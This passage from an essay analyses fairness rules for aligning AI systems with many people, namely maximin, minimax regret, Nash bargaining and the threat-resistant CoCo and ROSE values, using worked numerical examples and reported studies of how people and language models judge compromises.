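| Long answers | 2 | 7 | 2 | −2 | **2** |

With the original numbers, maximin selects medium answers. Subtracting 4 from the experts' rewards makes it select short answers, which experts like best, and subtracting 4 from the novices' rewards makes it select long ones, which novices like best. Neither subtraction changes anyone's preferences. Maximizing the sum would select short answers in all three cases, because subtracting a constant lowers the total for every answer length by the same amount.

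A developer can set the zero point by measuring each group's gain over the original model, but the size of the gains still affects which answer maximin chooses. If one group can gain at most 0.1 from any answer and another can gain 5, maximin gives the first group its favourite answer as long as the second gains at least 0.1. Maximin therefore tends to favour people who hardly care which answer is given, unlike the sum, which favours decisive annotators.

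Mukherjee and colleagues state a related result, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model spreads its answers most evenly, which would again be the group with the weakest preferences. But this cannot hold for every choice of zero point, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change its rank without changing its ideal model.

### A group that nothing satisfies

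A third group added to the example, the critics, dislikes chatbots and scores short and medium answers at 1 and long answers at 1.1. Maximin selects long answers because their lowest score, 1.1, is the highest minimum. Compared with medium answers, the critics gain 0.1 and the experts lose 4. The choice would be the same if the experts had scored medium answers at 1,000. The novices like long answers, but their preferences don't affect the outcome either. As long as both other groups' scores stay above 1.1, the critics' slight preference determines the choice.

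The prediction-based version of maximin has the same flaw. Ramesh and colleagues' objective penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each annotator's choice. If one group chooses at random between two options, no model can get that group's average penalty below log 2, or about 0.69. A model that gives each option a probability of one half for another group also gets a penalty of 0.69 there. It can therefore achieve the best possible worst-case score without learning anything about the second group, and training will keep shifting weight to the first group, whose random choices it can't learn to predict.

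### Four repairs

Leximin, called leximax earlier, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off group. If the critics scored all three versions at exactly 1, maximin would rank them equally, while leximin would select medium answers, where the next-lowest score is 5. Leximin therefore stops an optimiser from wasting benefits for everyone above the minimum. It doesn't help with the 0.1 difference in the critics' scores, because those scores are not tied, and scores learned from data almost never tie exactly. Treating small differences as ties would help, but a chain of small differences can add up to a large one, so the comparisons may form a cycle.

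**Minimising the largest regret** removes the critics' control. The best scores available to experts, novices and critics are 9, 7 and 1.1.

| Version | Experts' regret | Novices' regret | Critics' regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Medium answers | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | **3** |
| Long answers | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Medium answers win under the regret criterion. Subtracting a constant from a group's rewards has no effect on regret, because it lowers the group's best score by the same amount, but multiplying the rewards can change the result. If the novices' rewards were ten times as large, long answers would win. Using regret therefore shifts control from the group that can gain least to the group with the most at stake, or to the group whose reward model has the largest scale.

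Wider search can make this worse. Suppose the developer adds a fourth version, written in dense jargon, which experts score at 20, novices at −10 and critics at 1. The experts' best score rises from 9 to 20, which raises their regret under medium answers to 14 and under short answers to 11. Short answers now have the lowest worst-case regret, even though the jargon version is not chosen. An optimiser that finds a very high-scoring option for one group can therefore shift the shared model towards that group, much as a utility monster attracts resources when the objective is the sum of utilities. Minimising worst-case regret is also generally much harder computationally than maximising the worst-case value, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*.

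**Welfare floors** limit how much total welfare the optimiser must give up to help the worst-off group. If the developer maximises the sum with a floor of 1 for every group, it chooses short answers, for a total of 13, and the critics' extra 0.1 no longer affects the choice. Above the floor, however, maximising the sum still leads to a corner solution, and the novices get only 3. A floor of 4 for every group would be impossible to meet, since the critics never exceed 1.1.

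Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest setting the floor at the highest achievable minimum, which is always feasible, and maximising the weighted sum among the models that reach it. If every weight is positive, the result is Pareto optimal. But here the floor would be 1.1, and the critics would again determine which model is chosen. A small error in the floor need not hurt the worst-off much. For a related method with m rewards, *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves that an error in the threshold lowers the minimum by at most (√m + 1) times the size of the error.

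**Limits on how groups are defined** can remove the critics' veto. Suppose the developer sets a minimum group size and merges the critics with an equal number of novices. The merged group's average scores are 2, 3 and 4.05, so maximin selects medium answers. But the critics' dissatisfaction no longer shows in the average, and maximin does not protect a minority within a group. If every annotator is instead a separate group, a single person whom nothing satisfies can control the model.

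MaxMin-RLHF groups people by their preferences, so it could put people who are hard to please in one group and then train the model for them. Fixing the groups in advance by language or country would make that less likely, but it would miss minorities that nobody had thought to list, which was a reason for learning the groups from data.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls meant maximin for social institutions and primary goods, not for satisfaction scores. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), it applies only once those institutions secure equal liberties and fair opportunities, and it compares people's lifetime shares of goods such as income and wealth. Rawls defines the worst-off group by social position and suggests unskilled workers or people with less than half the median income.

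This definition rules out the critics' veto. In a 1982 essay, Rawls compares a person content with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines. An index of primary goods treats them alike if their incomes are equal, because Rawls holds adults responsible for their tastes. Amartya Sen objected that the index also ignores people who need more for reasons they cannot help, such as a disability. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a primary good might be accurate answers in the user's own language. Applying maximin to the accuracy of those answers would protect many minorities without giving control to people who simply dislike chatbots.

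Harsanyi criticised Rawls's use of maximin in a 1975 article in the *American Political Science Review*. Both imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls argued that such people would guard against ending up in the worst position, while Harsanyi argued that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and therefore maximise average utility. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a person in New York can keep a tedious, badly paid job or fly to a much better one in Chicago. Because the plane might crash, a person following maximin would stay in New York, however small the risk.

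In an example closer to the liver case, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months from treatment. Maximin requires treating the second patient, who is worse off either way.

Rawls (1974) had already answered part of this in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. He called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that did not rely on the second. The example of the flight to Chicago counts against only the rule for uncertainty. Rawls also held that the standard of fairness applied to large institutions, not to a doctor deciding whom to treat. Harsanyi replied that it would be strange for basic moral principles to change with the scale of the problem.

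The restriction to institutions is easier to defend as practical advice. A tax system affects people for life, and they cannot easily leave it. Rawls also argued that people may be unable to honour an agreement that could leave them destitute. Neither point applies to a chatbot that gives someone an answer that is too long, though both might apply to an AI system that ran a country's welfare benefits.

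Rawls also considered the objection that maximin would forgo a billion dollars for the better-off to save the worst-off a penny. He replied in *A Theory of Justice* that real institutions don't face such choices, because the feasible set is too restricted and gains to one group tend to spread to others. This is plausible for a legislature comparing a few tax laws, but much less so for an optimiser that can search every policy it is able to carry out, because maximin will select an option that gives up the billion to save the penny if even one exists.

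## Nash bargaining over the values of all people

Maximin gives strange results when people's utilities are not on a common scale, and nobody has such a scale for eight billion people. The Nash product doesn't need one, so it appeals to people who want a powerful AI system to serve everyone's values. But it requires a disagreement point, and the obvious choices for humanity as a whole all cause problems.

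### Nash's axioms and theorem

Nash did not model how two people haggle. The 1950 paper lists conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet and proves that only one rule meets them all. *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the modern version, which has four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: the bargain is Pareto optimal.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility.
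- Invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a person's utility does not change the bargain.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change their choice.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximise the Nash product.

The product satisfies invariance because multiplying A's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to A's utilities also adds it to A's utility at the disagreement point, so A's gains don't change. Subtracting 4 from one group's rewards, which changed the chatbot that maximin selected, therefore cannot change the Nash solution.

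In the division example, A's utility is 2x and B's is 1 − x. Invariance lets us double B's utility to 2 − 2x. The two people are then interchangeable, because reversing any feasible pair of utilities gives another feasible pair. Symmetry and efficiency therefore give each person a utility of 1, so x = 1/2.

For other feasible sets, Nash rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have a total above 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where utilities total 2. Symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set, and independence makes it the solution for the original set too.

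*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that the efficiency axiom can be replaced by a requirement that both people gain over the disagreement point. In the division example, a rule that wasted half the good might choose utilities of (1/2, 1/4). Halving everyone's utilities produces a smaller triangle that still contains this point. Independence then requires the rule to choose the same point again, but invariance requires it to choose (1/4, 1/8), so no rule that satisfies both axioms can make the wasteful choice.

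Independence of irrelevant alternatives is useful when an optimiser searches widely. Under the minimax-regret rule, adding a jargon-filled chatbot that nobody selected changed which of the others won. Under the Nash solution with a fixed disagreement point, a new option instead either wins, perhaps as part of a lottery, or leaves the choice unchanged.

### Moving the disagreement point

If A would have a utility of 1/2 without any agreement and B would still have nothing, the product in the division example becomes

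(2x − 1/2) × (1 − x)

This peaks at x = 5/8, so A's share rises from 1/2 to 5/8. A needs a quarter of the good to match the disagreement point, and the rule splits the remaining three quarters equally.

Nash had a natural disagreement point because he considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. If they don't cooperate, each carries on alone. That assumption fails for humanity, since people can help or harm each other without consent.

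Game theorists often use the payoff that each player can guarantee, whatever the other does, as the disagreement point. In an example from *Bargaining*, one player can guarantee 15/7 and the other 2, and the Nash solution gives them 25/7 and 24/7, a gain of 10/7 each. But the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out that in a whole society, a person's guaranteed payoff is what they would get if everyone else on Earth tried to make the world as bad as possible for them.

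Using the worst outcome that others could inflict as the starting point can bring back the corner solution. Suppose hostile neighbours could push A and B down to −2 each. The product of their gains is then (2x + 2)(3 − x), where x is A's share of the good. This is largest at x = 1, so A gets everything. When the starting point is terrible enough, every ordinary outcome is a huge gain, and maximizing the product of huge gains is much like maximizing their sum. If the neighbours could hurt only B, and only down to −1, A would again get everything, and B would get nothing because B is easier to harm.

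A commenter on Kosoy's post defends this disagreement point, arguing that it guarantees nobody will end up below it and leaves plenty of room for agreement. Both claims are true, but the guarantee is weak because it only rules out outcomes worse than universal persecution.

Another candidate for the disagreement point is a world with no humans. But suppose one person prefers that world to every other. The Nash solution considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than at the disagreement point, and any outcome with people in it is worse for this person. The empty world is then the only option left, so it counts as optimal. If just one person in a billion held this view, about eight people would hold it. Kosoy adds that most other disagreement points have the same problem, since anyone who likes the disagreement point best can block every change.

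### Kosoy's recursive proposal

Kosoy's solution is to work out the disagreement point from smaller groups. With one person, the AI simply maximises that person's utility. For a larger group P, it follows three steps:

1. For each member j, find the best outcome for the group without j, in a world where j does not exist.
2. Set each person's disagreement payoff to the lowest payoff that person gets in any of those outcomes.
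3. Maximise the product of everyone's gains over these payoffs.

A person's lowest payoff usually comes from the world without that person. Kosoy takes the minimum over all the worlds to ensure that some feasible outcome is at least as good as the disagreement point for everyone.

To show that the proposal resists outliers, Kosoy considers n selfish people and one misanthrope. A selfish person gets 1 for existing and 0 otherwise, while the misanthrope's payoff is minus the number of people who exist. Under the proposal, each selfish person exists with probability n/(n + 1).

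With n = 1, the misanthrope's ideal world is empty and gives both people 0. The selfish person's ideal world gives the selfish person 1 and the misanthrope −1. The lowest payoffs are 0 for the selfish person and −1 for the misanthrope. If the selfish person exists with probability p, the product of the two people's gains over their lowest payoffs is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2, matching the formula.

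With n = 2, the AI first has to solve the problem for each pair.

| World optimised for | First selfish person | Second selfish person | Misanthrope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish people | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| First selfish person and misanthrope | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Second selfish person and misanthrope | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Disagreement point (lowest in column) | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The product is p × p × (2 − 2p), which peaks at p = 2/3, again matching the formula. If the two people care about themselves and also about how many of them exist, the same method raises the probability to 3/4.

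This is far better than an empty world, but it still gives the misanthrope some of what they want. With n selfish people, the expected number who don't exist is n/(n + 1), which is just under one person even when the population is large.

Further misanthropes make matters much worse. Each one's disagreement payoff comes from a world that already includes the concessions to all the others, and each then bargains for a further reduction. With k misanthropes, the definition implies that each selfish person exists with probability

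n/(n + 1) × n/(n + 2) × … × n/(n + k)

One selfish person facing two misanthropes has a 1 in 6 chance. For eight billion selfish people and 300,000 misanthropes, about one for every 27,000 people, the chance is 0.4 per cent. If the misanthropes' disagreement payoff had stayed at −n, the chance would have been above 99.99 per cent. The proposal therefore limits the influence of a lone outlier but not that of a small movement.

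The same commenter worried about a procedure that considers making people disappear. Kosoy replied that the AI would do so only if enough people wanted it strongly enough, but the misanthropes example shows that very few people can be enough. Kosoy also suggested a version that keeps everyone in existence but ignores j's preferences when optimising for the others. Under this version, the disagreement point could include fates worse than death if the others wanted j to suffer. Kosoy expects neither version to reward threats, a problem best grouped with misreported preferences.

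### Preferences about other people's lives

The misanthrope has an extreme form of what Kosoy calls "nosy" preferences, which concern how other people live. Milder ones are common. Kosoy gives the example of a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and don't want it to happen anywhere.

In another discussion, Kosoy considers Nash bargaining with everyone's death as the disagreement point, and warns that it could go badly for infamous people whom millions want to harm. Suppose a million people each gain 1 from staying alive and an extra 0.001 from making one hated person as miserable as possible. That person gains 1 from a good life and nothing from a miserable one. If h is the amount of harm, from 0 to 1, the product is

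(1 + 0.001h)^1,000,000 × (1 − h)

The Nash product peaks at about h = 0.999. At that point, the hated person loses all but about a thousandth of a good life to satisfy a wish that hardly matters to anyone who has it.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative rule 25 years after Nash. It gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. In this example, the hated person would keep about 99.9 per cent of a good life. But the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so if an optimiser finds a wonderful option for one person, the outcome can shift towards that person even if the optimiser never chooses that option.

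Kosoy also proposes a "denosing" operator. It evaluates each outcome for a person as if everyone else's experiences were what that person would like them to be, so only the person's own experiences and things that nobody can observe affect the altered utility. The AI bargains once with these altered utilities, then uses the result as the disagreement point for a second bargain with the real ones. In the second round, people can still make trades that benefit both sides, such as each giving up something the other finds repellent.

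Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a person might want to experience a perfect simulation of somebody else suffering. Denosing would leave this wish in place because it concerns the person's own experiences, yet the simulation may contain a victim. Kosoy hopes that a more fundamental theory of which computations count as other people will solve this problem, but does not yet have one.

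### Deep Democracy

*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John 2025) recommends a less technical version of the same ideal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) John has in mind people who would like AGI to share their values but who lack the power to make that happen, think it would be wrong, or fear that everyone else would try the same. Their next-best option is to align AGI with a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". Unlike majority rule, such a process would give even very unusual values some place in the future. It would also hedge against one mistaken moral theory taking control of everything.

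The post mentions bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, but doesn't choose a mechanism. In the comments, John leans towards Nash bargaining and suggests that everyone could rate outcomes from 1 to 10, with the winner being the outcome whose ratings have the highest product. A commenter asks what would happen if 49 per cent of people wanted to spread nature, 1 per cent objected because wild animals suffer, and the rest didn't care. John answers that the 1 per cent would have a small influence, and that the two sides could probably agree on something better, such as spreading nature without sentient animals.

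Whether a small minority has any influence depends on where the utility scale starts. Suppose 49 people want more nature and one wants less. Let x be the amount of nature, from 0 to 1, with utility x for each supporter and 1 − x for the opponent. The product of utilities, x^49 × (1 − x), peaks at x = 0.98, so the opponent gets a 2 per cent reduction in nature. On a scale from 1 to 10, the utilities become 1 + 9x and 10 − 9x, and the product is largest at x = 1. The opponent then gets nothing, as when the sum of utilities is maximised. The product no longer protects people from their worst outcome, because that outcome now has a utility of 1, above the implied disagreement point of zero. On this scale, any minority no larger than a tenth of its opponents loses completely, unless the two sides find a compromise.

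John prefers a single bargain covering all issues to a separate bargain on each. A single bargain can be better for everyone. Suppose Ann values getting her way on one issue at 9 and on another at 1, while Ben's values are the reverse. If they bargain separately and settle each issue by a coin toss, each has an expected utility of 5. A single bargain gives each of them the issue they care about more, for a utility of 9.

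The Nash product reflects only how a person's concerns compare with each other, so someone who cares ten times as much about everything gets no extra influence. This is hard to reconcile with John's claim that outcomes would depend on how much people care. John acknowledges a related weakness, that the logarithm gives a person's strongest preferences little more weight than weaker ones, and thinks quadratic voting might do better.

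One commenter objects that Deep Democracy is close to being good by definition, since nobody would oppose "deeply capturing" everyone's values, and that any actual system would have to make trade-offs. The commenter also doubts that there will be a moment when somebody chooses the values of "the AGI". Companies may go on selling many models that carry out specific instructions, and customers would avoid one that kept pursuing a grand moral plan. The commenter adds that trade already gives society a detailed way of responding to what people want. Central processes would then be needed mainly where trade fails, for example because some people have nothing to trade, and redistributing wealth might deal with that.

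John agrees that trade works well if people start out roughly equal. That condition matters because trade also has a disagreement point: whatever people already own. Like any rule that allows only Pareto improvements, trade can leave the poor with very little. It also does nothing for people harmed by a deal they were not part of. But the complaint about vagueness is justified, since a change as small as starting a scale at 1 can eliminate the protection for minorities that John claims.

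Another commenter had tried Nash bargaining in a simulated parliament of moral views and found that the results were very sensitive to the default. When each view's default was to spend its own slice of the budget, there was often no compromise to make, because every view preferred its own slice to any adjustment. In the commenter's numerical example, option A gives two moral views gains of 2 and 10 over the status quo, and option B gives them 4 and 6. B has the higher product, 24 to 20. If the gains are measured from the worst possible world instead, they might be 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B, which gives A the higher product, about 120,000 to 80,000. John replied that defaults are a problem and that making the system workable would probably mean sacrificing somebody or some ideal.

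### Zero gains and one-off lotteries

One person who cannot gain over the disagreement point makes every Nash product zero, as does a device with no usable link in a wireless network. Engineers can remove the device, but removing a person from a bargain over humanity's future is much more serious. Kosoy thinks some filtering of outliers might be necessary, which would require someone to decide whose values are too unusual to include.

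Because a single utility of zero makes the whole Nash product zero, maximizing the product can also give people who value few things great influence over the allocation. *The Cost of EFX* (2026) includes an example in which four indivisible goods go to three people, one of whom values only the fourth good. Every allocation with a positive product must give that person the fourth good, even if it is worth almost nothing to them and a great deal to somebody else.

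Researchers sometimes add a constant to everyone's utility to avoid zeros. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) adds 5 when choosing settings for simulated agents. In a game about harvesting apples, choosing by the product instead of the total reduced the harvest only slightly, from 1,405 apples to 1,353, and divided it much more evenly. But adding a constant lowers the disagreement point, so a person with nothing no longer makes the product zero. In one five-agent comparison, the setting with the highest product left one agent with nothing. In another game, choosing by the product favoured settings that made agents equal by reducing what they produced.

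Invariance to rescaling causes a different problem when there is only one indivisible good. Suppose two people want the last dose of an antivenom. A snake has bitten one of them, who would gain 40 years of life. The other wants it for a collection and would gain the equivalent of an hour. If the first person gets the dose with probability p, the product is

40p × (one hour) × (1 − p)

The sizes of the gains only scale the Nash product, so it is largest at p = 1/2 and the rule amounts to a coin toss, as in the earlier medicine example. With n people, each gets a 1/n chance, regardless of need. Maximizing the sum of the gains would instead give the dose to the person with the snakebite.

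In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) think that such trivial results partly explain why the Nash product has received relatively little attention. They recommend applying it to people's average welfare over many repeated allocations, such as daily access to a fast traffic lane. Suppose the lane has one place each day. The place is always worth 1 to Ben, but it is worth 9 to Ann on one day in ten and 1 on the others. A daily coin toss gives Ann an average of 0.9 and Ben 0.5. Giving Ann the place only on her urgent days, and Ben the place on all other days, maximizes the product of their averages. Ann still averages 0.9, and Ben's average rises to 0.9.

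Here the rule can respond to need without comparing Ann's needs with Ben's, because it compares each person's urgent days with their own ordinary ones. Repetition does not help with the antivenom, though, and would not help with a decision about humanity's future that an AI makes only once.

### Do people prefer the product or the sum?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule matches people's judgements. They asked American adults to imagine that a local health department was considering three proposals, each with a different benefit for three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. Participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a visit by these amounts:

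| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 153 − 100 = 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the two rules selected different proposals, with 216 responses in each of four conditions. When participants saw only the numbers, 54 per cent chose the proposal with the highest product and 17 per cent chose the one with the highest sum. When they also saw charts, between 67 and 76 per cent chose the proposal with the highest product. That proposal led by a wide margin whether the chart showed the sum as an area or the product as a volume.

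The charts seem to have mattered because the task was hard. In scenarios where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of people without a chart chose it, and random guessing would have achieved 33 per cent. Maximin also favours the third proposal in the table, so that scenario can't distinguish it from the product, although Moore and colleagues report that people preferred the product in a separate comparison. Every benefit was also measured from zero. If each group would have been $100 worse off without an agreement, the product would have favoured the second proposal as well.

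When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios where the rules agreed, it did better than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. Smaller models chose almost at random. Moore and colleagues also looked at existing data and found that the two rules disagreed in 15 per cent of cases in a collection of moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine experiment.

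Newer evidence places the British public's views between the sum and the Nash product. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale of 0 to 10. If going from 2 to 3 was worth 100, the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. Under the sum it would be 100, and under the Nash product, measured from zero, about 26. In the one-parameter family described earlier, the answers correspond to a = 0.48, almost halfway from the sum to the product. The value of a was between 0.5 and 0.7 among people who found the questions fairly clear, and slightly below zero among the 21 per cent who said the questions made no sense to them.

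Estimates of people's aversion to inequality also depend on how researchers ask. Layard and Oparina compare their result with a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If going from 2 to 4 is worth 100, those answers make going from 8 to 10 worth between about 2 and 12. The product would make it 32, and Layard and Oparina's respondents put it above 50. The gambles therefore imply more aversion to inequality than the product does, and Layard and Oparina's result implies less.

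Language models' choices depend on the task too. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign jobs to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of different ability. Most of the 20 favoured efficiency and gave the best workers far more of the jobs. Random assignment beat 15 of them on a score that multiplied equality by efficiency. Threats and temptations in the prompt made the models' allocations more equal. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) finds that when nobody would rather have someone else's share, most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, call an allocation fair more often than people do. They call it fair less often than people do when it meets only a weaker standard.

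*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models with people on problems about dividing goods. People often chose the most equal outcome, even when it had drawbacks. The models rarely proposed it unless it had other advantages. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the fairest option from a list, they consistently chose the most equal one. A model that agrees with people about a few given proposals may therefore choose differently from them when it has to search for a solution itself.

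## Threats and misreported preferences in bargaining

The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point and the utilities, and people can influence both before an AI calculates it. A person can gain by making disagreement worse for others or by misrepresenting their own preferences.

In the division example, A got everything when hostile neighbours could push B's disagreement utility down to −1. The result is the same if A can do the harm itself, even if it never does. A threat to lower B's disagreement utility to only −0.2 would still raise A's share from 0.5 to 0.6.

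### Choosing a threat in advance

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, dropped the earlier paper's assumption that neither person can affect the other without consent. Each side first commits to a threat, then names the payoff it wants. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. If not, both carry out their threats, so the pair of threats determines the disagreement point.

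Many pairs of demands are stable, because when two demands exactly use up what is available, neither side gains by changing its own. Nash selected one pair by assuming that incompatible demands have some chance of succeeding anyway. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as that chance shrinks to zero. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give the choice a stronger justification by formalising a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue.

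Threats are easiest to analyse when the two sides can pay each other and each extra dollar is worth the same to both. They then do whatever produces the largest total, M, and split the gain over disagreement equally. If disagreement would leave A with d₁ and B with d₂, A ends up with

(M + d₁ − d₂) / 2

A's best threat is therefore the one that gives A the largest lead over B, even if it also hurts A, while B's best threat is the one that makes that lead as small as possible.

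Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, show that in this setting the main theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash and Harsanyi, lead to the same solution. They split the game into a cooperative part, in which both sides want the largest total payoff, and a competitive part, in which each wants the largest lead over the other. The result is the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

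Suppose two hot-dog sellers can each work at a beach or an airport, with these daily earnings in dollars:

| | Bob at the beach | Bob at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the beach | Alice 120, Bob 80 | Alice 200, Bob 100 |
| Alice at the airport | Alice 100, Bob 200 | Alice 60, Bob 40 |

Alice and Bob can earn at most $300 together. In the competitive part of the game, Alice gets a larger lead by going to the beach whatever Bob does, and Bob limits that lead to $40 by going there too. The CoCo value is therefore $170 for Alice and $130 for Bob. To reach these payoffs, Alice works at the beach, Bob works at the airport, and Alice pays Bob $30 to stay there. If Bob carried out his threat to come to the beach, he would lose $20 and Alice would lose $80, and the payment is half the difference between those losses.

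### Getting paid for a weapon

That outcome looks like ordinary commercial rivalry. In the online post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor accepts such results in toy examples but warns that the CoCo value encourages people to invent "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes". If one side gains an option that it doesn't care about and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value awards that side an extra $500. For example, if Bob could do $1,000 of damage to Alice's business, Alice's payoff would fall from $170 to −$330 and Bob's would rise to $630.

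People may waste money building the weapon even though nobody uses it. Suppose it costs $100. If only Bob builds one, he comes out $400 ahead. If Alice builds one too, the threats cancel and each loses $100.

With more than two people, the CoCo value averages what each person adds to a team over every way of dividing the group into two opposing teams. As in the two-person case, a person who makes a threat collects half the damage they could do, so someone who could do $1,000 of damage to each of a million others would collect $500 from each, or $500 million in total. An optimiser applying this criterion would give an enormous share to whoever could do the most damage.

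A threat that also hurts the person making it may not be believable. If talks fail, Bob will earn more at the airport than by carrying out his threat to follow Alice to the beach. Abreu and Pearce regard enforcement as a problem in Nash's one-off model, but a much smaller one when two people deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. An AI that applied the CoCo formula would award Bob the $30 even if he would never have carried out the threat, so enforcement would be irrelevant.

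### The axiom that fails

The CoCo value follows from a list of reasonable-looking axioms, so avoiding its results means rejecting at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the axiom that having extra options never leaves a person worse off.

A short argument shows that the axiom gives each player exactly their CoCo payoff. Suppose Alice could only carry out her best threat, and Bob had a button that gave both of them their CoCo payoffs. A sensible Bob would press it. If Alice then regains her other options, she cannot end up with less, by the axiom. Removing the button changes nothing, because the two could arrange the same payoffs without it. Alice must therefore get at least her CoCo payoff. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and since the two payoffs add up to the largest possible total, neither can get more.

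The game of Chicken makes the axiom doubtful because it shows that an extra option can leave a player worse off. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Going straight while the other swerves is worth 2, swerving alone is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves and the driver gets 2. If the car has a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving, which lowers the driver's average to 1.

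Diffractor concludes that the argument for the CoCo value confuses two situations. People might pay a lot to somebody who could not avoid attacking them, but that is no reason to pay somebody who could choose not to attack.

### A fallback that both sides would follow

Diffractor instead proposes accepting a fallback only if each side would want to do its part after talks failed. The two sides then split any gain over that fallback equally. Formally, the fallback is a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan that nobody gains by deviating from alone. The plan may depend on a shared random signal. In Chicken, for example, the drivers can toss a coin to decide who swerves, and the one chosen will do so because a driver who knows that the other will go straight prefers to swerve. Allowing shared signals also makes such plans much easier to compute than ordinary equilibria.

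For the hot-dog sellers, the only such fallback is Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport. It already produces the largest total, so Alice keeps $200 and Bob keeps $100. If Bob could do $1,000 of damage but would lose even a cent by doing it, no equilibrium would include the attack, and Bob would gain nothing from the threat. If the attack cost him nothing, he would have no reason to avoid it, and some equilibria would include it.

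Diffractor admits two large gaps in the theory. First, many games have several correlated equilibria, and the theory does not determine which is fair. In Chicken, for example, "A always swerves" and "B always swerves" both qualify. Second, with more than two people, what a group could get on its own depends on whether everyone else would act as a single team or separately, and each assumption again allows many equilibria.

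Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which gives a single answer when people can pay each other. A coin toss decides who has the initiative. That person chooses a move and pays the other just enough to choose the response that produces the largest total instead of the one that is best for the responder. The other person then offers to switch to the best joint plan overall and keeps whatever the switch adds to the total. Each person's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two results of the toss.

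If Alice has the initiative, she takes the beach, Bob goes to the airport anyway, and she keeps $200. If Bob has it, he takes the beach. Alice could earn $120 by following him there or $100 at the airport, so he pays her $20 to go to the airport and keeps $180. On average, Alice gets $160 and Bob gets $140.

The next table adds two kinds of attack. Either would do $1,000 of damage to Alice and cost Bob a cent. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's, to the nearest dollar.

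| Rule | No attack possible | Attack wherever Alice goes | Attack only if Alice goes to the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 170, 130 | −330, 630 | 100, 200 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 200, 100 | 200, 100 | anything from 200, 100 to 100, 200 |
| ROSE value | 160, 140 | 160, 140 | 150, 150 |

The unconditional attack doesn't change the ROSE value because it reduces Alice's earnings by the same amount whatever she does. The payoff Bob must leave her falls by $1,000, but so does the total, so he can't keep any more. The conditional attack helps Bob because Alice now goes to the airport without any payment, so he keeps $200 when he has the initiative. His gain averages $10, and a more destructive attack would not increase it. Diffractor therefore describes the ROSE value as resistant to threats, not immune. The conditional case is probably more realistic, since anybody who can attack everywhere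 can usually attack selectively.

The conditional attack also turns the equilibrium fallback into a game of Chicken. It is now also an equilibrium for Bob to take the beach and Alice to stay away, in which case Bob never has to pay the cent.

The ROSE value also removes the corner solution in the division example. A gets half of the good even if A could push B down to −1, because the disagreement point affects the outcome only by limiting how much each person could demand. Without money, though, a game can have several ROSE outcomes, and people would still have to choose among them.

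### Can a harsh commitment be rational?

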